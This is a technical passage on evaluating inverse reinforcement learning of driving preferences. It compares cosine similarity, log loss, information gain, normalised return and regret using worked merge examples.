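| 1, 1 | −1 | −4 | −0.125 | 0.693 | −0.351 |
| 100, 100 | −100 | −400 | −12.5 | 2.996 | −10.423 |
| 3, 1 | 0 | −8 | 0 | 1.040 | 0.121 |
| 30, 10 | 0 | −80 | 0 | 2.191 | 1.272 |
| 300, 100 | 0 | −800 | 0 | 3.342 | 2.423 |

At a ratio of 3 to 1, every tenfold increase in the weights adds 1.15 to the log likelihood, without limit. This is because larger weights describe a more consistent driver, who is more likely to produce an exactly optimal demonstration. At any other ratio, increasing the weights eventually lowers the log likelihood, because the first term falls in proportion to the weights while the second grows only logarithmically. The data therefore determine the direction of the weight vector but not its length.

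A second demonstration with a slightly different action would determine the length of the weight vector. If the driver chose 0.7 once and 0.8 once, the most likely weights would be a = 150 and b = 50, since the model then has the same average and spread as the two choices. An MPC driver never produces that spread in the same situation. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* keeps the weights from growing without limit by subtracting a small multiple of their squared length from the objective, so the size of the weights depends partly on how large that penalty is.

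### What CIOC costs and what it leaves out

In a drive of 50 steps, u has 100 entries. Each one affects the car's later states, so its corresponding entry in g adds up effects over the rest of the drive. The computation needed to solve with H grows with the cube of the drive's length. Levine and Koltun reduce this to linear growth by ignoring the curvature of the car's dynamics, and report similar results without that shortcut. A 100 by 100 matrix is small for a modern computer, so a rebuild of the merge could probably keep the full Hessian.

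CIOC requires smooth features, but the merge's nearest-lane feature is not smooth. Its slope flips sign halfway between two lanes, and a merging car has to cross that point. The gradient and Hessian at the recorded positions on either side do not reflect the flip. Wu and colleagues also found that CIOC was sensitive to noisy data and to the choice of features, and that the Hessian occasionally caused numerical problems.

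Looking only at small changes also leaves out the driver's largest decision, which is whether to merge or overtake. CIOC learns nothing from this choice because the two manoeuvres are too far apart for a quadratic approximation to cover both. Levine and Koltun accept this loss so that they can learn from drivers who are only locally optimal. The feature-space Gaussian does compare the two manoeuvres, so the Bayesian and CIOC columns in Chan and colleagues' results are based on different evidence from the same drives.

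*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses slopes with respect to the actions, but estimates them from many demonstrations. The method trains a diffusion policy, which produces expert-like actions by removing noise from random ones. During training, the policy learns how the log probability of an action changes with the action. For a Boltzmann-rational expert, this slope is proportional to the slope of Q. The method fits Q to the slopes and then computes the reward from Q, without planning with a trial reward.

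The slope of Q with respect to actions determines Q only up to an unknown offset b(s) in each state. Adding b(s) to Q adds b(s) − γb(s′) to the reward, which is a shaping term, so the demonstrations can't determine it. Chen and colleagues choose an offset that keeps the implied rewards small and gives a value of zero to states where the task has ended. On six maze and manipulation tasks, training took 41% to 69% less time than with the fastest competing method, and the recovered rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones. None of the tasks involved driving. The diffusion policy also couldn't learn a slope from an MPC demonstrator whose actions had no spread in a given state.

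### Starting from the true weights

When Chan and colleagues ran CIOC on the merge, they set the Boltzmann parameter β to 10,000 because their demonstrators optimise, whereas the usual model assumes a noisy driver. This multiplies the gradient g and the Hessian H by 10,000, so the penalty for a nonzero gradient in the log likelihood grows 10,000 times, while the second term gains only a constant.

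With a linear reward, however, multiplying β by 10,000 is the same as multiplying all the weights by 10,000. If nothing limits the size of the weights, the weights that maximise the likelihood point in the same direction for any β. A large β can still change the result, because it changes where the optimiser starts and how soon it stops.

Chan and colleagues also started the optimiser at the true weights to keep it from getting stuck in a poor local optimum. This suits their question of how much the best possible learner can infer from the driving, but it is far too generous as a test of CIOC, since no one knows a real driver's true weights.

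The optimiser's starting weights can also supply information that the driving lacks. Suppose the one-action example has a third feature identical to the second. Only the sum of their weights affects the likelihood, so the likelihood has the same slope in both weights, and a standard gradient-based optimiser never changes the difference between them. If it starts at the true weights, that difference is correct before any learning happens. The merge's right-lane and nearest-lane features are a similar pair once the car is near the right lane, so a high similarity between true and recovered weights might partly reflect the starting weights.

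A low similarity is harder to dismiss, because the optimiser must have moved away from the true weights to weights with a higher likelihood, unless the numerical search failed. This happened with the seven-step driver. One possible reason is that the recorded drive isn't a local optimum of the total reward, even if every plan behind it was. A driver who plans three steps ahead may speed towards a slower car and then brake hard, when easing off earlier would have earned more over the whole drive. The gradient for that drive isn't zero at the true weights. Chan and colleagues don't describe how CIOC uses the known horizon. Comparing each action with the short plan it came from would be more faithful, but the learner would have to reconstruct the rest of each plan, which requires the planning that CIOC avoids.

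CIOC can start from other weights, but log|−H| may then be undefined, because the demonstration may lie in a valley of the reward instead of on a peak. In the one-action example this happens at a = −1 and b = 0.5, where H is +1. Levine and Koltun add a dummy feature with zero gradient and a Hessian of minus the identity matrix, and double its weight until the likelihood is defined. In the example, a dummy weight of 2 is enough, since it brings H to −1. The optimiser then gradually reduces the dummy weight to zero. Mehrdad and colleagues start their own method with a weight of 0.01 on every feature and never use the true weights, although they know them.

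A reimplementation could run CIOC from several random starts, keep the weights with the highest likelihood, and compare their likelihood with that of the true weights. If the true weights have a higher likelihood, the optimiser failed to find them. If they have a lower likelihood, a better search won't help, because the problem is in the likelihood function or the demonstrated driving.

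## Scoring the recovered weights: cosine similarity and log loss

Chan and colleagues use cosine similarity to compare CIOC's single estimate with the true weights. They score the Bayesian posterior by log loss, which depends on its probability for the true reward.

### Cosine similarity

For true weights w and recovered weights ŵ, the cosine similarity is

cos(w, ŵ) = w · ŵ / (‖w‖ ‖ŵ‖)

The dot product in the numerator multiplies each true weight by the matching recovered weight and adds the results. The bars stand for a vector's length. Vectors that point the same way score 1, perpendicular vectors score 0, and opposite vectors score −1.

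Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of both vectors, so (10, 10, 10) scores a perfect 1 against (1, 1, 1), although the Euclidean distance between them is 15.6. This suits IRL because rescaling a reward doesn't change the best plan. The learner can get the scale of the weights wrong only if the driver is Boltzmann-rational with a known noise level, and cosine similarity would miss that error.

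As a running example, take a driver with three options. The features are penalties, added up over the whole drive:

| Trajectory | Speed | Lane | Proximity | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | −4 | −1 | −2 | −7 |
| Overtake off the road | −1 | −6 | −1 | −8 |
| Drive straight on | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |

The true weights are (1, 1, 1), so the driver merges. Estimate P is (2, 1, 1), which doubles the weight on speed, and estimate Q is (1, 4, 1), which quadruples the weight on the lane. Their cosines are

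- P: 4 / (√3 × √6) = 0.943
- Q: 6 / (√3 × √18) = 0.816

P scores higher, although a car that drives on P overtakes off the road and a car that drives on Q merges.

### The alignment metric

Researchers who learn driving preferences from comparisons call the cosine similarity between the recovered and true weights the alignment metric. Sadigh and colleagues introduced it in 2017, and Bıyık and Sadigh used it a year later to test whether their learners were converging on the true weights. Their learner keeps a probability distribution over weights, but the metric uses only the mean. Narrow and wide distributions can have means that point the same way, so the metric doesn't measure the learner's uncertainty.

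In 2020 Wilde and colleagues rescaled the cosine to a weight error, ½(1 − cosine), which is 0.029 for P and 0.092 for Q. They objected that a small weight error can still produce a poor path, and that the error is the same in every scene, so it doesn't show how an imperfect estimate will perform in a new scene. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues used the cosine alongside a measure of how much true reward the learned path earns.

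In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) measured how well cosine similarity correlates with the reward earned in the Driver simulation. They drew sets of 100 random weight vectors, picked some as true weights and treated the whole set as estimates of them. The correlation averaged 0.45 but ranged from −0.39 to 0.96 depending on the simulated user and the scene. Because the estimates were drawn at random without any learning, most were probably much further from the true weights than a good learner's would be. The correlation could be different among estimates close to the true weights.

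Cosine similarity has remained in use despite the criticism. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, used it on Driver with 100 random true weight vectors, and added a second score to make up for its drawbacks. They left out the reward earned by driving because they were studying how to learn a reward, not how to optimise one. This reasoning has some merit, since computing a cosine requires no controller and a planning fault can't lower it. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, similarly note that when a reward is scored by the policy trained on it, a failure in training can be mistaken for a failure in the reward. But they also warn that simple comparisons of parameters correlate poorly with how differently two rewards function.

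### The score depends on the units

Suppose the experimenter records the speed penalty in a unit ten times larger. Merging now has a speed total of −0.4 instead of −4. To keep every return as it was, each speed weight has to grow tenfold, so the true weights become (10, 1, 1), P becomes (20, 1, 1) and Q becomes (10, 4, 1). Every car drives exactly as before, but the cosines rise to 0.998 and 0.961. Recording the lane penalty in a unit ten times smaller even reverses the ranking:

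| Units | True weights | Cosine of P | Cosine of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1, 1) | 0.943 | 0.816 |
| Speed unit ten times larger | (10, 1, 1) | 0.998 | 0.961 |
| Lane unit ten times smaller | (1, 0.1, 1) | 0.949 | 0.979 |

Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest weights. In the second row, an estimate of (1, 0, 0), which puts no weight on the lane or on other cars, would score 0.990.

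Ordinary unit choices can change the cosine similarity. If a feature is a squared speed error, switching from kilometres per hour to metres per second multiplies its weight by 3.6², or about 13. The merging study measures speeds and distances in the simulator's own units, and its collision term is on another scale. Its cosines are therefore not comparable with those from Driver, or from a reimplementation of the merging task that scales the features differently.

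The usual remedy is to standardise the features. The experimenter fixes a set of trajectories, divides each feature by its standard deviation over that set, and multiplies the feature's weights by the same number. Over the three trajectories in the example, the standard deviations are 1.70 for speed, 3.68 for lane and 0.82 for proximity. The standardised cosines are 0.952 for P and 0.941 for Q, whatever the original units, so most of P's lead came from the units.

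Standardised cosines depend on the set of trajectories used to compute the features' standard deviations. If cars rarely come close in that set, proximity has a small standard deviation and its weight has little effect on the cosine, even if a single collision would matter more than everything else in the drive. The experimenter should choose the set before seeing any results, and publish it.

### Features that overlap or never vary

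Standardising doesn't help when two features measure nearly the same thing. In the merge, the right-lane and nearest-lane features do this near the right lane, where only the sum of their weights matters. If the true weights on speed, right lane and nearest lane are (1, 1, 1), then (1, 2, 0) and (1, 5, −3) give the same reward at every moment there, but their cosines with the true weights are 0.775 and 0.293. A learner can therefore have a low cosine even when it has recovered everything that could be learned from the driving. When the two features differ slightly, shifting weight from one to the other barely changes the likelihood, so a small flaw in the learner's model could move the estimate a long way.

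A feature that never varies in the demonstrations gives no evidence about its weight. On an empty road the proximity total is zero for every trajectory, so a learner can recover (1, 1, c) with any value of c. The cosine similarity to the true direction (1, 1, 1) is 0.816 for c = 0, 1 for c = 1 and 0.686 for c = 10, and the difference comes entirely from the learner's starting point or its prior. It is best to leave such a weight out of the cosine and list it separately.

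An even better option is to collect driving in which the feature does vary, possibly from other drivers. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan et al., 2026) pools demonstrations from many agents that share an environment but have different rewards. An agent can miss parts of the environment if others visit them and a few shared patterns account for how all the agents choose. If drivers differ in ways those patterns don't capture, pooling could assign a driver the wrong preferences where that driver's own data is missing.

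*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures recovery by a weighted parameter error instead of a raw difference between weights. A similar correction to the cosine uses the covariance matrix C of the features over a set of trajectories. It replaces w · ŵ with wᵀCŵ, and the lengths of w and ŵ with √(wᵀCw) and √(ŵᵀCŵ). The result equals the correlation between the total rewards that w and ŵ give to those trajectories, so it compares reward functions instead of weights. It doesn't depend on the features' units, and it stays the same when the weight on a constant feature changes or when weight moves between identical features.

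### How high random weights score

With three features, the cosine between a fixed vector and a random direction is equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 to 1. About 9% of random directions therefore do at least as well as Q, which has a cosine of 0.816, and about 3% do at least as well as P.

That comparison is too easy, because the experimenter usually specifies that the features are penalties, which makes the weights positive. Random directions with only positive weights have an average cosine of 0.866 with (1, 1, 1). About 23% of them score at least as high as P and 73% at least as high as Q, so Q is worse than a typical guess by this measure.

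If weights can be positive or negative, the baseline falls as the number of features grows. The typical size of a random cosine is 1/√k for k features, which is 0.58 for three and 0.06 for 256. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) reports a cosine of 0.85 between true and recovered rewards in a grid world with 256 cells. It notes that a random reward should score around 0, which assumes that random rewards are as often negative as positive. Under that assumption, a score of 0.85 is far better evidence of recovery in the grid world than it would be with three driving features.

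A fair baseline guesses at random, with the same prior information as the learner. Suppose the learner is given lane and proximity weights of 1 and only has to choose a speed weight from 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. If the true speed weight is 1, random guesses have an average cosine similarity of 0.930 with the true weights. An experimenter can draw several thousand such guesses, score them against the true weights using the same standardised features, and report the average score and the share of guesses that beat the learner.

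### Log loss and information gain

For a posterior, the log loss is

−log P(w\* | ξ)

where w\* stands for the true weights and ξ for the demonstration. Chan and colleagues average it over true rewards and demonstrations. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A learner that gives the true reward a probability of 1 has a log loss of 0, and a probability of one half gives 0.693. Before seeing any driving, a learner with four equally likely rewards gives each a probability of 1/4, for a log loss of log 4, or 1.386 nats. If the average after inference is higher than that, the learner would have done better to disregard the demonstrations. There is no upper limit, since a probability of 0.01 already costs 4.605.

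Information gain measures how much the demonstrations reduce the learner's uncertainty. The uncertainty in a set of probabilities p is their entropy, −Σ p log p, which is 1.386 for four equal probabilities and 0 when one of them is 1. The information gain is the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posterior.

The entropy of a posterior doesn't depend on which reward is true. Suppose the posterior is 0.97 for one reward and 0.01 for each of the other three. Its entropy is 0.168, but the log loss is 0.030 if the favoured reward is the true one and 4.605 if it isn't. The post *introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* uses posterior entropy to compare two learners, one of which makes a wrong assumption about what options the person had. The difference in entropy shows which learner is more certain, but a wrong assumption can make a learner certain of the wrong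 reward.

Under two conditions the log loss and the entropy agree on average. The true rewards have to occur as often as the prior implies, which for a uniform prior means testing each one equally often, and the demonstrations have to come from the same model that the learner uses as its likelihood. Then, among all the cases in which the posterior gives some reward 70%, that reward is the true one 70% of the time. The average log loss is therefore

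Σ P(ξ) Σ P(w | ξ) [−log P(w | ξ)]

with the first sum over demonstrations and the second over rewards. The inner sum is the entropy of the posterior, so

log loss + information gain = entropy of the prior

With four equally likely rewards, the two scores add up to 1.386.

The sum is a useful check when the second condition is in doubt. An overconfident learner has a log loss above its average entropy, which pushes the sum above 1.386, while an underconfident learner has a sum below 1.386. For the four invented drivers used earlier to explain the merging study's likelihood, again with a spread of 0.02, the log loss averages 0.446 over the four possible demonstrations and the information gain is 0.715, so the sum is 1.161. The learner is underconfident because it allows for noise, even though each demonstration matches the true driver's features exactly.

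Chan and colleagues use a likelihood of that kind for the merge, yet at every horizon their log loss and information gain add up to 1.386 or 1.387. They may have calculated the gain by subtracting the log loss from log 4. The sum would also come out right if the learner could sort the four rewards into groups that drive differently but had no way to choose within a group. In both cases the second score adds nothing to the first. For a learner that identifies the group with certainty and splits its probability evenly inside it, the log loss takes one of five values:

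| How the four rewards make the car drive | Log loss |
|---|---|
| All differently | 0 |
| Two alike, the other two each different | 0.347 |
| Two pairs | 0.693 |
| Three alike, one different | 0.824 |
| All alike | 1.386 |

In the fourth row, three of the four true rewards get a probability of 1/3, which gives a log loss of 1.099 each, and the other gets a probability of 1, which gives a log loss of 0. No learner can beat these averages with the same driving and a uniform prior, because the demonstrations don't distinguish between rewards in the same group.

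Log loss also depends on units when the weights are continuous, because the posterior is then a density. Multiplying one weight by ten spreads the density over a range ten times as wide, which raises the log loss by log 10, or 2.303. The prior's log loss rises by the same amount, so the improvement over the prior stays the same. Finite lists of rewards do not have this units problem, but improvement over the prior is also the number to use when lists differ in length. Chan and colleagues' small decision problems have 64 candidate rewards and start from a log loss of 4.159, so a score of 1.386 would mean considerable learning there but none in the merge, which starts from 1.386.

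Log loss also doesn't depend on how close the wrong candidates are to the true weights. If the true speed weight is 1, a posterior split evenly between 1 and 2 scores the same as one split evenly between 1 and 4. Candidates that differ only in scale, such as (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2), count as different rewards, although an optimising demonstrator's driving could not distinguish them. The experimenter should remove such duplicates from the list. Ellis and colleagues similarly object that information gain gives the same importance to a parameter that affects only a few trajectories as to one that affects most of them.

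### Which score to use

The choice of score depends mostly on whether the learner returns a single estimate or a posterior. Log loss can't score a single estimate, because treating CIOC's weights as certain would give 0 if they were exactly right and infinity otherwise. The cosine of the standardised weights is reasonable for a single estimate if the features don't overlap much and experimenters also report a random baseline. For a posterior over a list of rewards, log loss is the better score because it penalises misplaced confidence, and experimenters should report the prior's log loss for comparison. Those who want to know whether the learner's confidence is justified should calculate the entropy separately.

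Neither score can be computed when the true weights are unknown. The second score that Bıyık and colleagues added can still be computed, because it is the log likelihood of a person's answers to new comparison questions. It measures how well the learner predicts those answers, so the units of the features don't matter. Wilde and Alonso-Mora note that the result depends on which questions are in the test set.

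When a true reward exists, the weights are also worth publishing as ratios. P's ratio of speed weight to lane weight is twice the true ratio, and Q's is a quarter of it, whatever units the features use. Neither cosine similarity shows which preference the learner got wrong, or in which direction.

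## Scoring the driving that results: normalised return and regret

An experimenter who knows the true reward can also have a car drive on the recovered reward and measure how much true reward the car earns. This takes three steps:

1. A controller looks for the trajectory with the highest return under the recovered weights.
2. The experimenter computes the return of that trajectory under the true weights.
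3. The experimenter rescales the result so that it means something outside this one task.

In the running example, the driver's true weights are (1, 1, 1), estimate P is (2, 1, 1) and estimate Q is (1, 4, 1):

| Trajectory | True return | Return under P | Return under Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | −7 | −11 | −10 |
| Overtake off the road | −8 | −9 | −26 |
| Drive straight on | −10 | −10 | −40 |

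A car that maximises P overtakes, because −9 is the highest return in P's column, and earns a true return of −8. A car that maximises Q merges and earns −7, the highest true return possible here. The recovered returns affect the score only by determining which trajectory the car chooses, so Q's error of 30 for driving straight on doesn't affect the score.

### Regret and related scores

Let R\* be the true return of the best trajectory, R̂ the true return of the trajectory that the recovered reward leads to, and R₀ the true return of some simple baseline. Then

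regret = R\* − R̂

normalised return = (R̂ − R₀) / (R\* − R₀) = 1 − regret / (R\* − R₀)

Chan and colleagues use normalised return for the merge, with a car that goes straight ahead at constant speed as the baseline. P scores (−8 + 10) / (−7 + 10) = 0.67 and Q scores 1, which reverses their order by cosine similarity, where P had 0.943 and Q had 0.816. The CIOC results for the merge contain a similar reversal. An estimate with a cosine of 0.999 had a normalised return of 0.939, while one with a cosine of 0.940 had 0.981.

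A normalised return below 0 means the car did worse than the baseline. A score slightly above 1 is possible in practice. Chan and colleagues can't compute the best trajectory in their simulator, so their R\* presumably comes from the best drive an optimiser found, and another drive could beat it.

Levine and Koltun tested CIOC by measuring reward loss, which is regret. They started the evaluation from 32 random states outside the training set, so a reward that worked only near the demonstrations would do badly. They also computed globally optimal paths for both the true and the learned reward, by solving a coarse grid version of the task and then fine-tuning the result, so that demonstrations that were only locally optimal couldn't lower the standard of comparison. They used this method for a simulated robot arm and for navigation on a plane. It requires a true reward, which their human driving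 data lacked, and a task small enough to solve on a grid.

Two other scores use ratios. In 2020 Wilde and colleagues described preferences as costs and defined the path error as the true cost of the learned path divided by the lowest possible cost, minus 1. The following year, Wilde and colleagues adapted this to rewards as the relative reward, R̂ / R\*. P's scores in the merging scene are:

| Score | Best value | P |
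|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0 | 1 |
| Normalised return | 1 | 0.67 |
| Path error | 0 | 0.14 |
| Relative reward, inverted for negative returns | 1 | 0.88 |

All four measure the same mistake, which lost the car one unit of true reward, but they differ in how they scale that loss. Regret doesn't scale it, so multiplying the true weights by ten also multiplies the regret by ten, and losses from different tasks aren't comparable. Normalised return compares the loss with the 3 units between the best driving and the baseline, and path error compares it with the lowest cost of 7.

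These scores don't change when the experimenter records a feature in different units and adjusts its weight to match. They are also unaffected by weight differences that never affect the driving, such as a shift of weight between the right-lane and nearest-lane features while the car stays near the right lane.

If an estimate makes several trajectories equally good, the experimenter should report the normalised return of the worst one, or at least the average across them. With all weights at zero, the controller may return any of the three trajectories in the example, so the normalised return could be 1, 0.67 or 0.

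### Ratios of returns

P's plain relative reward is −8 / −7 = 1.14, which would make overtaking score higher than the best possible driving. Wilde and Alonso-Mora therefore invert the ratio when rewards are negative. They add that rewards need to be normalised if they can take either sign.

Even when every return has the same sign, the ratio depends on where zero lies. In drives of fixed length, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes nothing about which driving is best. It does change the ratio:

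| Added to every return | Best return | Return of P's drive | Plain ratio | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | −8 | 1.14 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0 | −1 | undefined | 0.67 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 93 | 92 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

An experimenter can add such a constant without noticing. A lane feature might reward closeness to the centre on a scale from 0 to 1, or penalise one minus the closeness. The two versions differ by 1 at every step and lead to the same driving, but the relative reward is different.

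This matters for Driver, where the 2020 study replaced its cost ratio with one minus a ratio of rewards. The true weights could be negative, so for some users the best available reward could be negative or close to zero. Wilde and colleagues don't mention a correction for such users.

### The choice of baseline

Normalised return avoids the problem of the zero point because it subtracts the baseline from both returns. The price is that someone has to choose the baseline. For P in the merging scene, four reasonable choices give four very different scores:

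| Baseline | Its true return | P's normalised return |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking off the road | −8 | 0 |
| A random choice among the three trajectories | −8.33 | 0.25 |
| Driving straight on | −10 | 0.67 |
| Hitting the barrier, at an invented cost of 50 | −50 | 0.98 |

A very poor baseline makes every estimate look good. Within a single scene, the choice of baseline can't change which of two estimates scores higher, but it does change the scores, and a reader will judge 0.98 differently from 0.25.

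The baseline's return can also be too close to that of the best trajectory. Suppose the true lane weight is 0.5 instead of 1. Overtaking and driving straight then both return −5, and merging returns −6.5. The baseline is now as good as the best trajectory, so the normalised return divides by zero. With a slightly higher lane weight, the normalised return would be defined, but a small regret would make it large and negative. A single fixed baseline therefore suits some true rewards better than others, which is a reason to publish the regret and the two reference returns along with the normalised score.

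As with cosine similarity, random guessing is a useful baseline. In the 2021 study, this baseline was a relative reward of about 0.5, measured before the simulated user had answered any questions. After 20 questions chosen at random, with answers limited to a preference or "about equal", the relative reward reached 0.93, which is less impressive from a baseline of 0.5 than it would be from 0.

### A second scene

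Now suppose the traffic is slower, so a car has to brake harder to merge. The speed, lane and proximity totals for merging become (−6, −1, −2), and those for the other two trajectories don't change. The true return of merging falls to −9, so overtaking, at −8, is now best.

A car using P still overtakes, but now scores 1. Under Q, merging returns −12 and overtaking −26, so the car merges and scores (−9 + 10) / (−8 + 10) = 0.5. The weights and cosines haven't changed, but the estimate that produced perfect driving in one scene produces the worse driving of the two in the other.

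Averaging normalised returns across scenes can favour one estimate over another even when both lose the same amount of true reward. P and Q each lost one unit in total, P in the first scene and Q in the second, but P's average normalised return is 0.83 and Q's is 0.75. The averages differ because the range between baseline and best driving is 3 in the first scene and 2 in the second, so the same loss lowers the normalised return more in the second. Dividing total regret by total range and subtracting the result from 1 gives both estimates 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. An experimenter who cares equally about every unit of true reward should combine scenes this way. Averaging the normalised scores is appropriate when each scene should count equally, regardless of its range.

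Wilde and Alonso-Mora give a similar example with a robot that moves at constant speed along curved paths. Its true weights on path length and jerk (the abruptness of its movement) are (0.5, 0.5). Two estimates, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), both have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true weights. For one destination, the first estimate gives a relative reward of 0.98 and the second gives 0.92. For another, the first gives 0.95 and the second produces the optimal path.

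### How weights turn into driving

The two kinds of score disagree because driving changes in jumps as the weights change. Suppose a learner gets the lane and proximity weights right in the first scene and estimates the speed weight as s. The recovered returns are −4s − 3 for merging, −s − 7 for overtaking and −10 for driving straight on. The car merges if s is below 1.33, overtakes if s is between 1.33 and 3, and drives straight on if s is above 3. The normalised returns for these three manoeuvres are 1, 0.67 and 0, respectively.

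When s rises from 1.3 to 1.4, the cosine falls only from 0.992 to 0.986, but the normalised return falls from 1 to 0.67. Raising s further to 2.9 lowers the cosine to 0.877 but does not reduce the return any further.

The path errors of random weight vectors also fell into a few clusters in Driver, so the effect is not just an artefact of using three trajectories. According to Wilde and Alonso-Mora, this happens because many different weights can lead to the same tight path round one side of an obstacle, and the planner switches to the other side only when the weight on path length is high enough.

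They also prove that however close the cosine is to 1, short of being exactly 1, the regret can be arbitrarily large. That sounds devastating for cosine similarity, but a short calculation shows where the large regret has to come from. Let f\* be the feature totals of the truly best trajectory and f̂ those of the trajectory that is best under the recovered weights ŵ. For any positive number c,

regret = w · (f\* − f̂) = (w − cŵ) · (f\* − f̂) + cŵ · (f\* − f̂)

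The last term can't be positive, because no trajectory has a higher return under ŵ than the one with totals f̂. Choosing c to make w − cŵ as short as possible then gives, for an angle θ of less than 90 degrees between the true and recovered weights,

regret ≤ ‖w‖ × sin θ × ‖f\* − f̂‖

For P in the first scene, the right-hand side is √3 × 1/3 × √35 = 3.4, and the actual regret is 1. The regret can grow without limit only if the feature totals can differ without limit. They can't on a particular stretch of road, so a good cosine does bound the regret, though often loosely. This guarantee also requires the controller to find the best trajectory under ŵ.

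### Evidence from learners

Both Wilde studies used preferences rather than demonstrations to learn the reward weights. An IRL algorithm may make different errors in the weights, but those errors affect the resulting driving in the same way.

The 2020 study compared two ways of choosing ten questions, with 200 repetitions. One method tried to reduce the learner's uncertainty about the weights. The other, based on regret, looked for pairs of plausible weight vectors where driving according to one would produce the most regret if the other were true. In Driver, the uncertainty-based method recovered the weights more accurately, but the driving was equally good. In the mobile-robot task, the methods recovered the weights equally poorly, but the regret-based method found the optimal path in nearly every run after five questions. The uncertainty-based method still had a mean path error of about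 0.15 after eight. Path error favours the regret-based method, because that method chose its questions to reduce that kind of error in the same task.

The 2021 study used a version of Driver with ten features. It drew 71 true weight vectors and simulated each user with four response styles, which made 284 runs per method. Users answered with a slider that showed how strongly they preferred one trajectory. After 20 questions chosen for the information they would provide, the cosine averaged 0.86 according to the text and 0.90 according to the appendix. With questions chosen by maximum regret, it was about 0.76. The relative reward was 1 with both methods. A perfect score was probably easier to reach because the study used 200 precomputed trajectories, so the estimated weights only had to rank the best of those first.

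That second result has a drawback. When users' answers contained little noise, a learner trained on maximum-regret questions was worse than one trained on random questions at predicting a user's answers about randomly chosen pairs of trajectories. Wilde and colleagues explain that the method concentrates on nearly optimal trajectories and learns little about how the user ranks the rest. A return score doesn't reflect this weakness, because it depends only on the top-ranked trajectory. The weakness matters if the reward is used to predict what other drivers will do, or if the best option is unavailable in a new scene.

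### Weights or behaviour

Scoring behaviour makes sense because users judge a car by how it drives, not by the weight its planner puts on lane position. The 2020 study also argued that a behavioural score is the better guide to new scenes, and tested this with 40 true weight vectors and 200 estimates of each. In Driver, weight error had a correlation of only 0.28 with path error in new scenes, compared with the 0.92 already mentioned for path error in the original scene. With the longer feature list, the correlation for weight error was 0.27. Only weight errors below about 0.01 (cosines above 0.98) reliably led to the optimal path everywhere.

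Wilde and Alonso-Mora later found a much weaker link in the same simulation. The correlation between relative reward in one scene and in another averaged 0.48, and ranged from −0.57 to 0.90. For a robot arm serving drinks, the correlation averaged 0.80 but was slightly negative in the worst case. They also prove that a relative reward just below 1 in training does not guarantee a relative reward above 0 in every possible test scene.

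Differences in set-up probably explain much of the gap between 0.92 and 0.48. Wilde and Alonso-Mora calculated correlations for individual users and scenes, while the earlier figure seems to pool the estimates for all 40 users. Pooling can raise a correlation if some users are easier to satisfy than others in every scene. Some of the later scenes were also so easy that almost any weights led to good driving, which left little variation to correlate. The order of the estimates carried over between scenes better than their values did, with an average rank correlation of 0.76. A good score in one Driver scene is therefore some evidence of good driving in another, but for any particular driver it is weaker evidence than the 0.92 suggests.

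Weights are worth scoring because they aren't tied to any one scene. If they are exactly right, a competent controller will drive well wherever the same features describe what the driver wants. A return applies only to the scenes in the test, and it mixes errors in the reward with failures of the planner. For example, if an optimiser gets stuck and outputs the overtake, even the true weights score 0.67 in the first scene. However, a cosine is a poor guide to how the car will drive unless it is very close to 1. Some of Wilde and Alonso-Mora's estimates for the robot on curved paths had cosines of about 0.95 and still earned less than a quarter of the reward on their rescaled plots.

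Regret over many unseen scenes seems the better main score for a reward that will control a car, with the standardised weights published beside it to help explain failures. Randomly chosen scenes may miss those where the recovered reward does badly. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest choosing some test scenes adversarially, by searching for those where it does worst.

### Scores in recent work

IRL papers from 2026 mostly score behaviour, partly because many of them represent the reward as a neural network, which has no true weights to compare with. Chen and colleagues trained a new policy on each recovered reward with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and ran it in the original environment. They counted successes in three mazes and completed subtasks in a simulated kitchen. In two harder manipulation tasks, they skipped the training and checked whether the recovered reward could separate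 good trajectories from bad ones. This check is easier to pass, because a fixed set of trajectories may not contain any whose recovered reward is too high, such as the overtake under P. A controller searches for the trajectories with the highest recovered reward, including those.

When a learner returns a posterior, driving also requires choosing which reward to optimise. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the trajectory with the highest expected return is the best one under the posterior's mean weights. With P and Q equally probable, the mean is (1.5, 2.5, 1), and the car merges in the first scene. Bajgar and colleagues test policies based on the posterior mean and cautious policies that aim for a good return under the least favourable rewards still plausible given the posterior. They separately check the posterior against samples from a slower, more accurate method.

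Villin and colleagues report the worst-case loss in unfamiliar environments, which is a form of regret. Of these papers, theirs comes closest to testing whether a recovered reward can guide driving in new environments, as it is supposed to. A high return in the training environment is weaker evidence of this, because a policy that merely copies the expert can also earn one there.

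## Comparing whole reward functions: distances and rankings

In the first merging scene, a car that follows estimate P overtakes and loses one unit of true reward. P also ranks continuing straight above merging, but this mistake doesn't affect its normalised return. P can also be scored by applying it and the true reward to the same set of drives and comparing the rewards they assign. This requires neither matching weights nor a trained driver. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such measures when the data include true rewards, which a simulator can supply for any drive.

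Each measure groups reward functions into equivalence classes, treating all the rewards in a class as the same. If a measure depends only on the best trajectory, P's class includes every reward under which overtaking is the best trajectory. The measures below use smaller classes, so they can detect more errors.

### Correlating returns

The simplest measure is the Pearson correlation between the true and recovered returns of a fixed set of trajectories, which is the same as the covariance-corrected cosine. In the running example, it is −0.33 for P and 0.97 for Q, so it ranks Q above P, in agreement with the driving results.

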